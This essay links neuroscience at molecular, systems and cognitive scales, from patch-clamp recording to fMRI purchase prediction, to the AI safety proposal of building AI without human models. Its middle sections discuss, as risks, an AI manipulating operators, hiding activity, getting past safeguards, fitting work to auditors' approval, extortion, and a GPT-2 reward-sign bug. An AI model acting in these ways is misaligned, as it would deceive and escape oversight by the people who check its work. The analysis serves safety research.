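# Molecular, systems and cognitive neuroscience: where knowledge of the brain becomes a model of human decision-making

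## Neuroscience at three scales and the case for AI that does not model people

Neuroscience is the study of the nervous system, which consists of the brain, the spinal cord and the nerves that run through the rest of the body. Some neuroscientists study single protein molecules in a cell's outer membrane. Others record from hundreds of cells at once in a living animal, or put people in a scanner and ask them to take a bet. The Society for Neuroscience's primer *Brain Facts* divides the subject along these lines into molecules and cells, the neuronal systems behind sensation and movement, and higher processes such as cognition and emotion. These are the molecular, systems and cognitive levels of neuroscience, though a fair number of studies span more than one.

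The division is also useful in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing harm. Some researchers in that field have proposed building AI that does valuable scientific work without learning how people think or what they want. This is at least easy to imagine for much of science, since a system could presumably study alloys for years and learn very little about what people want. Neuroscience is a harder case because it studies the organ people use to make decisions.

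Neurons are the nervous system's signalling cells, and a human brain has 80 to 100 billion of them, according to the Dana Foundation's *How Does the Brain Work, Grades 9-12* (2023). At rest, the inside of a neuron sits about 70 millivolts below the outside. If incoming signals shrink that difference to roughly 55 millivolts, the neuron fires an action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre. The fibre ends at a synapse, a narrow gap between one neuron and the next. The pulse releases a transmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and attaches to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving cell that respond to it. A circuit is a group of neurons connected so that they can do a job together, such as steering the eyes.

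### One experiment from each tier

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the action potential of a squid's giant nerve fibre as sodium rushing in, followed by potassium flowing out. Their account ran to over a hundred pages but, as Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2025) point out in *Celebrating 50 Years of Single-Channel Recording with the Patch Clamp*, never used the words "ion channel". An ion channel is a protein pore that lets charged atoms through the cell membrane. By the early 1970s there was plenty of indirect evidence for such pores, but nobody had observed one working in a living cell. The expected current was a few picoamps (trillionths of an ampere), and the background noise in ordinary recordings was at least ten times larger.

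Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann got round this by recording from less of the cell. They pressed the polished tip of a glass pipette, a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, against a frog muscle fibre, so that the pipette collected current from one patch of membrane. The pipette contained a chemical that activates the receptor for acetylcholine, the transmitter nerves use to signal to muscles. In the recordings they published in 1976, the current jumped between two levels, at random moments and for random lengths of time, as a single receptor molecule opened and closed.

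The remaining obstacle was noise from the imperfect seal between glass and membrane. Its size follows σ = √(4kTΔf/R), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, Δf the range of frequencies recorded and R the electrical resistance of the seal. With a seal of 100 megaohms and a range of one kilohertz, Catacuzzeno and Franciolini put the noise at 0.4 picoamps, close to the size of the signal. Neher, Sakmann and their colleagues later found that gentle suction could raise the seal to 10 gigaohms or more. A hundredfold rise in R cuts the noise tenfold, to 0.04 picoamps, which made the method, the patch clamp, a precise tool. The first recordings came from a muscle fibre, but channels of this general kind also produce the electrical signals of neurons. Researchers can use such a record to work out how long a protein stays open, but not to predict what an animal will do.

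In the systems tier, the animal's choice is part of the experiment. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, trained 139 mice across 12 laboratories on one task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. The mouse received water for a correct turn and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. The pattern ranged from vivid to invisible, and for stretches of 20 to 100 trials it appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, with no signal when the favoured side switched. The mice chose correctly on about 81 per cent of trials. Even when nothing was visible on the screen, they were correct 58.7 per cent of the time, because they had learned which side was currently more likely.

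While the mice worked, the team recorded through 699 insertions of needle-like probes, covering 279 brain areas. The reported total is 621,733 neurons, but many of these units mix the signals of several cells, and strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons. In many regions, activity in the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved was enough to predict which way the mouse would turn it. Earlier work had concentrated on the cortex, but some of the strongest signals also came from the hindbrain, the midbrain and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction method does not separate the choice from things that go along with it, such as the side on which the pattern appeared. This is still knowledge of how a brain arrives at a decision, but it is much less obvious that it is knowledge of how people decide, since people also lean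 towards whatever has recently been rewarded.

That uncertainty disappears with human subjects. In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007) used functional MRI to scan 26 people while they shopped. Functional MRI tracks brain activity indirectly, by detecting the increase in oxygen-rich blood a few seconds after a region becomes more active. Each person saw a product for four seconds, then its price for four seconds, then had four seconds to buy it or decline. They bought about 30 per cent of the 80 products. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain involved in anticipating gains, rose with how much they liked the product. Activity in the insula, a region linked to anticipating losses, was associated with decisions not to buy.

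The researchers used activity in these two regions and a third, at the front of the brain, to predict purchases. They were right 60 per cent of the time, modestly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Asking people worked far better. On a rough scale of fit from 0 to 1, a statistical model that used only their stated liking for the product and the price they would have paid scored 0.528, compared with 0.105 for brain activity alone and 0.533 for the two together. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the questionnaire, because people filled it in after the scan, when they had already made their choices, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

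Data from this tier also record human choices directly. Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues (2019), in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, released brain scans of 108 people, each of whom considered 256 bets with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. The dataset also includes the participants' answers, which are missing for only 194 of the 27,648 trials. An AI trained on the whole dataset could learn a good deal about how people treat money from the answers alone. Earlier studies had found that people typically refuse such bets unless the possible gain is at least twice the possible loss, and even that simple rule is a small model of human choice.

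### Reasons to keep people out of the model

A human model is any part of an AI system's knowledge that lets it predict what people will think, want, approve of or choose. Much safety research deliberately relies on such models. Nobody knows how to write down human values in full, so the usual plan is for the system to learn them from what people say, do and approve of. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons to be wary of this approach and calls for more practical work on systems that don't use human models.

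Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking a system's work. They imagine an AI that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its builders first test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. If the system has information about tunnels and timetables but almost none about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had few other ways to make it look good. If it also has an accurate model of human approval, it may have fitted the design to what the builders will approve, and their own judgement is the only check they have. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of the material, so that as the mark rises, it becomes weaker evidence of what the student knows.

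Leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem. Builders who reject every odd-looking design, and then debug the system until its designs stop looking odd, are selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimize for approval every time it searches for an answer. The argument also depends heavily on the judge being a person. If a laboratory measurement can settle the question, as it can for a prediction of how long a channel stays open, the audit stays fairly independent even if the system models people.

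A system can also have ordinary bugs, where the theory behind it is sound but the programmers implement it badly. Its behaviour will still depend on what it knows, but in ways nobody intended, so Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that this knowledge had little to do with human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which could be horrific in a system meant to pursue what people value but only a nuisance in one meant to solve puzzles. A small version of this happened while OpenAI was tuning its GPT-2 language model on human ratings, when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed a second term in the calculation, which kept the text fluent when it would normally have broken down. The model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which the raters had instructions to mark very low. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had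 finished.

A faulty system with a good grasp of psychology could also use it against its operators. If it can foresee which loopholes people will overlook, it can more easily hide its activity or persuade someone to let it past a safeguard. Kumar and Garrabrant think that, among possible designs, systems that model humans accurately are close to systems that manipulate them. They add that if a system holds an accurate copy of human values and cares about them, a hostile party can extort it by threatening to violate them. They attribute this risk to inadequate security, but it seems to be a general feature of bargaining, since anyone who cares about something can be blackmailed with threats to harm it.

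The last two reasons rest on the possibility that a very good model of a person starts to resemble a person. The model might be able to suffer, so running it carelessly could wrong it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well might come to contain parts that pursue goals its builders never chose. Kumar and Garrabrant think the extra risk from such unexpected agents is small. Neither reason has much force against crude knowledge, such as a rule of thumb about refusing bets, because it doesn't resemble a person.

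They acknowledge several difficulties with doing without human models. A system might be superb at proving theorems or building materials atom by atom, but it would be unclear how to use those abilities to reach a future people want, because nothing in the system represents what they want. The tasks themselves can also carry information about people. A transit network is designed for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever designed it. Explicit task specifications are fragile too, since people reliably forget to mention things they care about, and the obvious remedy is a machine that can work out what they meant. Finally, a system without human models may perform worse. Some human mental abilities may be worth copying for their own sake, and copying them could bring in a good deal of information about human preferences.

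Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their case as decisive, and Garrabrant debated it again in 2021 with the safety researcher Rohin Shah. Kumar and Garrabrant advise deciding early whether modelling people is a good idea, because it should be done either very well or not at all.

### STEM AI

The most direct attempt to turn this caution into a design is STEM AI, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). The proposal is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a trained model, to make sure it does not represent anything outside those subjects. The hope is to get a powerful problem solver that is far less able to deceive people than a system with a detailed model of human behaviour.

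Hubinger thinks a system that does not model people could still be dangerous. In the limit, the best solver of STEM problems would probably still develop aims that put it at odds with humans, because some aims help with almost any goal. The design therefore relies on preventing that kind of goal-seeking in practice. Leaving out human models might make this easier, since modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one. The sandbox could also fail if a model that thinks only about permitted subjects creates another model that does not. Hubinger suggests either preventing the system from searching internally for ways to reach a goal or ensuring that any such search ignores the longer-term consequences of its output.

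A STEM AI could work on protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major diseases, and Hubinger thinks the gains could easily exceed those from any other kind of advanced AI. But it could not help anyone work out how to make the next AI safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. Every other proposal in the comparison might be able to help. A STEM AI might even make matters worse by producing technology that speeds up the building of powerful AI without matching progress on controlling it.

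As a partial remedy, Hubinger suggests pointing the system at applications that might help with safety, "such as whole-brain emulation". Such an emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to behave like the original brain. Hubinger calls it quite unclear whether this is possible or would help. The suggestion also puts neuroscience inside the sandbox, and it conflicts badly with the aim of avoiding human models, because a working emulation of a human brain would be about the most complete human model possible and an obvious candidate for mind crime. The early steps towards one look harmless, since they would include measuring channels and tracing connections between cells.

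The leading AI systems of 2026 are far from STEM AI. Their developers train them on huge amounts of human-written text, then adjust them using human judgements of their answers, among other things. Kumar and Garrabrant had identified human text and video as a likely source of models of humans, and thought an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to form them.

To let an AI study the brain without modelling people, its developers would have to draw a line somewhere between experiments on frog muscle fibres and brain scans of shoppers. Where along the three scales does neuroscience begin to model people? Could an AI do worthwhile research below that point without learning what lies above it?

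## What counts as a model of human decision-making

The definition of a human model used so far is very broad. Taken literally, it could cover the resting voltage of a neuron, since people could not make decisions if that voltage were zero. It certainly covers the knowledge that a particular colleague always orders fish. These facts are so different that a rule against human models means little unless it specifies which kind of knowledge it forbids.

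### Five kinds of knowledge

Tissue knowledge consists of facts about human cells and molecules that by themselves predict no choice. One example is how long a receptor in a human neuron stays open. Even ten thousand facts like this would not predict whether the person the cell came from would take a bet.

A shared decision algorithm is a procedure that humans and other animals both use to decide or learn. Evidence accumulation is a well-studied example. A monkey or a person watches a cloud of dots, some drifting together to the left or right and the rest moving at random, and reports the direction of drift. A single glimpse is unreliable, so the brain adds up the evidence over time and responds when the total reaches a threshold. A system that knows this can predict that both people and monkeys will be slower and less accurate when fewer dots drift together.

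Human-typical parameters are the settings and biases characteristic of how people use such an algorithm. In the simplest account of bets with even odds, a person accepts when the possible gain is more than λ times the possible loss, where λ measures loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, close to the two-to-one rule of thumb for such bets.

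A few numbers of this kind can go a long way. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compared a theory's prediction error with the error of a naive rule and with the lowest error achievable from the same inputs:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

Cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice that allows for loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, scored 95 per cent at predicting the cash value people put on lotteries. The best theory tested for predicting the mistakes people make when imitating a random sequence scored only 24 per cent. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) raises the possibility that prospect theory scored so well only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) found that a version with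 only two adjustable numbers predicted lottery valuations almost as well as procedures built on large language models, while ruling out many more of the patterns people might have shown. A fairly good model of how people value simple lotteries can therefore be written in one line. That is worrying for anyone hoping to keep such models out of an AI by limiting the amount of human data.

However, these estimates can change with the range of gains and losses on offer. In one experiment in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, with 382 people, the median λ was above 1 when gains covered a wider range than losses, below 1 when the ranges were swapped, and about 1 when they matched. This is hard to reconcile with Brown and colleagues' finding that few features of a study's design made much difference to its estimate, unless most studies offer a wider range of gains. It is also unclear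 whether the bias is specific to humans. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* suggests that it may have evolved because injury or hunger did more harm than comparable gains did good. If so, other animals probably have it too.

Mental content is what people believe, want, fear and say, including how they reason about one another. A shopper who expects the price to drop next week will leave a product on the shelf even if she likes it and can afford it, and no value of λ would reveal that expectation. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, list beliefs, desires, intentions and guesses about other people's thoughts among the processes behind human choices. They then try to predict people's moves in games from earlier moves, without representing any of those processes. This is reasonable to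 try in a repetitive game, because a stable belief will have affected earlier moves too, but those moves can't reflect a belief formed a minute ago.

An individual model predicts the choices of one particular person. People differ enough from the average for this to matter, even on something as simple as the loss-aversion parameter λ. *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety* reported an average λ of 2.039, with a spread of 0.625 either side. Going by λ alone, someone at the lower end of that range would accept an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, while someone at the upper end would refuse it.

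Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, modelled individuals with very small neural networks, often with only one to four units for animals. Each network took in a subject's last action and its result, then gave the probability of each possible next action. The networks predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than more than 30 standard models. People were harder to model, partly because each had made only 150 to 200 choices. The researchers therefore trained one large network on everyone's data, then used it to train a small network for each person. In mouse data, this method cut the number of choices needed to beat the best standard model from 3,000 to 350. General knowledge of how a population chooses greatly reduces the data needed to model one member, so a system with good human-typical parameters already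 provides part of what individual models require.

### Which risks need which knowledge

Most of the reasons for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* depend on some of these kinds of knowledge much more than others. For example, a system trying to talk an operator into ignoring an alarm would benefit from knowing that people try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain (a human-typical parameter), what the operator thinks the alarm means (mental content), and how this operator reacted the last few times it went off (an individual model). These matter far more here than anything about cells. But trial and error can replace understanding. A system that gets many attempts, and some signal of which ones succeeded, could find a message that works. A learning algorithm that humans share with other animals is probably also enough for some cruder kinds of manipulation, since unpredictable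 rewards keep both pigeons and gamblers playing.

An audit loses its independence when the system can predict the auditor's verdict. The system might be able to do this without representing what reviewers know or which details they check. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a program that predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a program might contain many correlations and nothing recognisable as a belief, but it would still compromise the audit. Inspectors who searched a system for explicit knowledge of human beliefs could miss it.

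The flipped-sign bug is worst in a system that represents what people want, which is again mental content, but the match is rather loose. A drug-design program with its sign reversed could search for the most poisonous molecule using only knowledge of tissue. Extortion also requires a system to represent what people value and to have an objective that depends on it, but very little content is needed, since representing that people do not want to die is enough for a serious threat.

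Mind crime depends on how closely a model resembles a person, so individual models with rich mental content seem to be the main concern. But nobody knows what makes a being able to suffer. Mice presumably can, and if that capacity comes from machinery they share with people, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a mouse brain would raise the same problem without modeling a human.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about systems that predict goal-directed reasoners does not require the reasoners to be human, so unexpected agents may need only a shared decision algorithm. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) also provide experimental evidence that decision-making machinery can arise without human data. They trained artificial networks on the moving-dots task. Each network received the raw pixels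 and earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, with a penalty of 0.1 for answering before or after the dots were on screen. The training included no data on how people or monkeys behave.

The trained networks were nonetheless faster and more accurate when the motion was clear. Their accuracy exceeded 80.3 per cent, the most any decision-maker could reach from a single time step, so they must have been combining evidence over time. About 73 per cent of the units in the layer that carries memory forward showed activity that built up faster with stronger motion, similar to that of some neurons in monkeys. The networks also switched choices partway through a trial, usually to correct a mistake. Networks trained only on noise-free dots did not, on average, beat the single-step limit, and networks without memory appeared to decide only when a single time step gave an extreme signal.

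The result gives only limited support to the worry about unexpected agents. Wispinski and colleagues built the networks to make choices, so it is no surprise that they did, and a program that picks left or right is far from one with plans of its own. The experiment still makes it hard to claim that removing human data removes decision-making.

### Garrabrant and Shah on task and feedback

In their 2021 debate, Garrabrant and Shah agreed that the main danger of modelling people is that it brings a system close to manipulating them. Garrabrant's reasoning had changed since the 2019 essay and now rested on what an overseer could hope to detect. Garrabrant thought that with perhaps twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for good reasons from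 one that models them in order to manipulate them. On this view, it makes sense to forbid all human models, even harmless ones, because that is the only boundary anybody could enforce.

Shah proposed rating how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of treating the matter as a yes or no. A system's place on the scale would depend mainly on its task. A system that sells things has to understand customers, however its developers train it, while one that does physics can know very little about people, even if people supply the training signal. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

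Garrabrant thought this understated the importance of the training signal. Their running example was iterated amplification, a proposal in which people break hard questions into easier ones, an AI learns to do the same, and the improved AI then helps with harder questions. If the people check only whether the final answer is right, they reveal little about themselves. If they also judge how the system reached the answer, it can learn what they find convincing. Shah had not appreciated this point before and largely accepted it. Shah guessed that judging the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a figure Shah admitted was made up, but add only 1 per cent to a marketing system.

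The same distinction applies to neuroscience. A system that learns only from recorded currents gets no information about neuroscientists, but it starts to learn about them once a neuroscientist grades each step of its argument.

Garrabrant also thought good decision-making might have a "core" that people possess but could not write down as code, and that is not specific to humans. If so, an AI could learn the core from people without learning much about them. Garrabrant suggested that, for physics questions, iterated amplification should work almost as well with well-intentioned aliens in place of the humans. Garrabrant was unsure whether such a core exists, and thought human oversight would bring in a good deal of other human information anyway. The dot-watching networks are mild evidence for a core, at least for simple perceptual choices, since training on reward alone led them to something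 like the primate solution. They provide much less evidence about decisions that involve other people.

A core of this kind would not necessarily be safe. An audience member pointed out that a system with a general understanding of agents might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant called thinking about agents in general "already scary, but not as scary", and Shah agreed that a strict version of the plan should probably exclude it too.

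Neither Shah nor Garrabrant expected AI without human models to work out. Shah put its chances at least a hundred times lower than those of the alternative with oversight, and worried about it more as systems became vastly smarter than people. If such a system had goals, it would seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people in its way, and it could do so quickly. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every available plan and wanted researchers to look at this one because so few had.

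### Entanglement, measured in bits

Garrabrant imagined testing a system for human models by checking whether its internal workings share information with what people do. A similar idea, entanglement, is how much a body of knowledge or data helps a realistic learner predict human choices, and its natural unit is the bit.

If people pick A or B equally often, a learner with no other data has 1 bit of uncertainty about each choice, the amount that one fair coin toss resolves. If some data let it predict correctly 60 per cent of the time, and it is equally reliable whether it predicts A or B, the remaining uncertainty is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits, so the data removed about 0.03 bits. Data that let it predict correctly 90 per cent of the time would remove about 0.53 bits, roughly eighteen times as much. The brain scans of shoppers predicted purchases with 60 per cent accuracy,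 so by this rough measure they removed very little uncertainty about what people would buy.

These are averages, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a score for single cases, which can be negative. Compared with a coin toss, a learner that gives its prediction a 90 per cent chance gains 0.85 bits each time it is right and loses 2.32 bits each time it is wrong. If it is right nine times out of ten, its average score is 0.53 bits.

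The standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here Y is the choice, X is the data, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the choice beforehand, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains given the data. If X and Y are unrelated, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information assumes the best possible use of X, however much computation that takes, so one could object that all physics is in principle about people. People consist of atoms, so a full description of the atoms in somebody's head, together with the laws of physics, would predict that person's choices about as well as anything could. If that counts as a human model, then every science contains human models.

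Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code. To anyone who can't break it, they are nearly worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore begin with a set V of predictors that a given learner is able to use, and define the usable information as

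I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The first term on the right is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve without the data, and the second is the lowest with it. The penalty is −log of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. If V contains every possible function, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a realistic V, the description of the atoms provides almost no information about a purchase, because only a learner with unlimited computing power could predict the purchase from it.

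This answer makes entanglement depend on the learner, so a dataset that today's systems can learn nothing from might be informative to later ones. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in work on fairness, where developers try to remove attributes such as race or gender from data by training against a network that is trained to predict them. On three standard datasets, the method worked against the type of network used in training but failed against others. Garrabrant had compared the search for human models to this technique, but said the technique would have to work much better. A developer who showed that one network could not predict human choices from a restricted AI's internal workings would learn more about that network than about the AI.

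The formula also assumes data paired with choices, such as a scan taken before each purchase, but a textbook isn't paired with anyone's choices. To measure the entanglement of a literature, researchers could train two otherwise identical systems, one with the literature and one without, then compare their penalties on the same set of human decisions. The result would also depend on what the systems had already learned. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what the data add to information the learner already has. A system trained on chemistry would learn a good deal from a paper on loss aversion, while Centaur, a language model tuned on the results of psychology experiments, would learn almost nothing.

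### Why channels should reveal less than circuits

One can argue formally that entanglement falls as neuroscience moves from behaviour down to molecules. Let C be the state of the ion channels in a person's brain, S the state of the circuits and Y the choice the person makes. If channels affect the choice only by changing what the circuits do, the data-processing inequality guarantees that I(C;Y) ≤ I(S;Y), so channel data cannot carry more information about the choice than the circuit state does.

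The proof is short, and *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a version of it. The information that channels and circuits jointly carry about the choice is the same whichever comes first:

I(C,S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(C;Y|S) = I(C;Y) + I(S;Y|C)

Channels (C) affect Y only through circuits (S), so once S is known, C adds no information about Y and I(C;Y|S) is zero. The information that circuits add once channels are known, I(S;Y|C), can't be negative. By the chain rule, I(S;Y) is therefore at least as large as I(C;Y).

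If a complete record of the channels determined what the circuits would do, it would carry as much information about the choice as a record of the circuits' activity, which the inequality allows. But the channel record would be far harder to use, because many different combinations of channels produce the same activity (neuroscientists call this degeneracy), and a learner would have to discover which differences don't matter.

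The premise also requires S to be the complete circuit state. Actual recordings capture a small share of the cells, so channel data might well add information about the rest. The inequality also fails for usable information, as Xu and colleagues show with encryption. Decrypting a message creates no new mutual information, but it makes the message far more useful to a reader. Similarly, a one-line note that an anaesthetic is acting on a certain receptor throughout the brain is enough to predict very reliably that the patient will not answer questions. A recording of every neuron would contain that information too, but a weak learner might fail to find it.

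A more important limit for restricted AI is that the argument covers only the state of one brain at the moment of one choice. No theorem about C and S limits what a scientific paper can contain. Papers about an ion channel may describe the illness that follows when it fails, or how patients behave on a drug that blocks it.

A literature can also teach a learner more than the facts printed in it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The learner may be able to reuse some of that structure on other tasks. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It started from a short set of rules and used no human games, yet ended up with a large network full of learned strategy. Epiplexity measures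 how much structure a learner picks up, but not what that structure is useful for, so even if a body of channel research scored high, it would take a direct test on human choices to show that it teaches anything about people.

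## Ion channels and synapses

Most of the theory behind channel research describes how ions, or charged atoms, move, and it applies about equally well to a squid, a crab or a person. It predicts a good deal about what a cell will do. Geneticists have tested whether it also predicts anything about what a person will choose, using data from more than a million people.

### From charged atoms to a spike

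A neuron contains a lot of potassium and little sodium, while the fluid around it contains the reverse. Protein pumps in the membrane use energy to maintain the difference. When potassium channels open, potassium leaks out, and because each ion carries a positive charge, the inside of the cell becomes more negative. That negative charge pulls potassium back in. At one particular voltage, the Nernst potential, the two effects cancel and no net current flows:

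E = (RT/zF) ln([outside]/[inside])

R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, z the charge on the ion (+1 for potassium) and F the charge carried by a mole of such ions. At body temperature, RT/F is about 26.7 millivolts. With potassium at 5 millimolar outside and 140 millimolar inside, the logarithm is −3.33 and E is about −89 millivolts. For sodium, at roughly 145 millimolar outside and 15 inside, E is about +61 millivolts. Opening potassium channels therefore moves the membrane voltage towards −89 millivolts, and opening sodium channels moves it towards +61. A resting neuron's voltage is much nearer the potassium value because most of its open channels let potassium through.

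Hodgkin and Huxley turned this into an equation for how the voltage changes over time:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane and C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, so the left-hand side is the current that charges the membrane. I is current from elsewhere, such as an electrode. Each of the other terms is the current through one type of channel: sodium, potassium or a constant leak. This current is the conductance, which measures how easily ions get through, multiplied by the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which the current would stop.

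The conductance g_Na is what the cell would have with every sodium channel open, and m³h is the fraction actually open. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured three m gates that must all be open at once, plus an h gate that shuts after the voltage rises. The potassium channel has four n gates. Each type of gate follows an equation of the form

dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m)/τ(V)

so m drifts towards a target value, m∞, over a time of about τ, and both depend on the voltage.

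This dependence produces the spike. A small rise in voltage opens some m gates, and sodium enters and raises the voltage further, which opens more gates. The cube makes the process abrupt. As the probability that each m gate is open rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the probability that all three are open together rises from 12.5 to 73 per cent. After about a millisecond the h gates shut, the slower n gates open, and potassium flows out and brings the voltage back down.

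Later models mostly add more channel types to the same equation. There are many of these models, and fitting them by hand is slow. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) used a flexible model whose eight parameters can be adjusted to reproduce 350 published models of a class of potassium channel. They trained a neural network on simulated currents to infer, from 55 features of a channel's response, the parameter values that could have produced it.

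### Synapses and how they strengthen

When a spike reaches the end of a nerve fibre, it opens calcium channels. Calcium is roughly 10,000 times more concentrated outside the cell than inside, so it flows in and binds to a sensor protein on the vesicles, small packets that each hold thousands of transmitter molecules. The vesicles then fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. At the junction between a frog's nerve and muscle, release grows with roughly the fourth power of calcium concentration, so halving the concentration cuts release to about a sixteenth. Release also depends heavily on chance, and at many synapses in the brain a spike often releases no transmitter.

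The brain's main excitatory transmitter is glutamate. It opens AMPA receptors, which let in sodium and close again within a few milliseconds. Many synapses also have NMDA receptors, which need more than glutamate (and a helper molecule, usually glycine or D-serine) to pass current. At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion plugs the pore, and it leaves only when the inside of the cell becomes less negative. In 1990 Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens described the block with a formula that modellers still use:

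fraction unblocked = 1/(1 + ([Mg]/3.57) e^(−0.062V))

Here V is in millivolts and [Mg] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell in millimolar. At 1 millimolar, about 4 per cent of the channels are unblocked at −70 millivolts and about 51 per cent at −20. The anaesthetic ketamine blocks the same pore. NMDA receptors close slowly, and their current can last tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so one input can still be affecting a cell when the next arrives.

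The NMDA receptor admits calcium only when the sending and receiving cells are active together. It needs glutamate, which the sending cell releases when it fires, and magnesium blocks its channel until the receiving cell is active. The calcium activates an enzyme called CaMKII, and the receiving cell then places more AMPA receptors at that synapse, so the next release of glutamate has a larger effect. Neuroscientists call this strengthening long-term potentiation. Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported it in 1973 in the rabbit hippocampus, a region important for memory. A smaller and more prolonged rise in calcium tends to weaken the synapse, because the cell removes AMPA receptors.

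Timing matters as well. Let Δt be the time from the sending cell's spike to the receiving cell's spike. A common approximation for the change in strength is

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

so a connection strengthens if the sender fires just before the receiver and weakens if it fires just after. With τ₊ at 20 milliseconds, a lead of 10 milliseconds produces 61 per cent of the maximum strengthening and a lead of 40 produces 14 per cent. Real synapses often depart from this curve, depending on how fast the cells fire and which other transmitters are around.

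The rule applies whatever the connection is for. The same change at a synapse could help an animal remember the way to water or make a child afraid of dogs, and the equations would be the same for both.

### Different channels, the same rhythm

The theory does well on questions about cells and small circuits, and drug binding is the simplest case. If a drug or transmitter at concentration D binds to a single site on each receptor, it occupies a fraction D/(D + K) of the receptors, where K is the concentration that occupies half of them. A cell's response often follows a similar curve. *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity* (Zambrano, 2026) describes measurements of the dopamine D4 receptor, whose gene contains a stretch of DNA that repeats a different number of times in different people. In hamster cells, the versions with two or four repeats needed about 16 nanomolar dopamine for half the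 maximum effect, while the version with seven needed about 37. On the simple curve, 16 nanomolar would produce half the maximum effect in the shorter versions but only about 30 per cent in the seven-repeat version. Geneticists later tried to connect the seven-repeat version with financial risk-taking.

Rhythms are harder to predict because many channels contribute to them. The standard test case is the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Conductances in such circuits can differ several-fold between individuals and still produce nearly the same rhythm, an example of degeneracy.

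Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, measured how much freedom this leaves. Near the best setting, a circuit's performance falls by about ½λδ², where δ is the distance moved along some combination of parameters and λ is the stiffness of that combination. For a given loss of performance, δ is therefore proportional to 1/√λ. In a three-cell model of the crab circuit with 20 channel parameters, λ varied by a factor of about 10¹⁰, so some combinations could vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same loss of performance. The combinations that can vary most generally involve several parameters changing together, and removing a channel altogether can still do damage.

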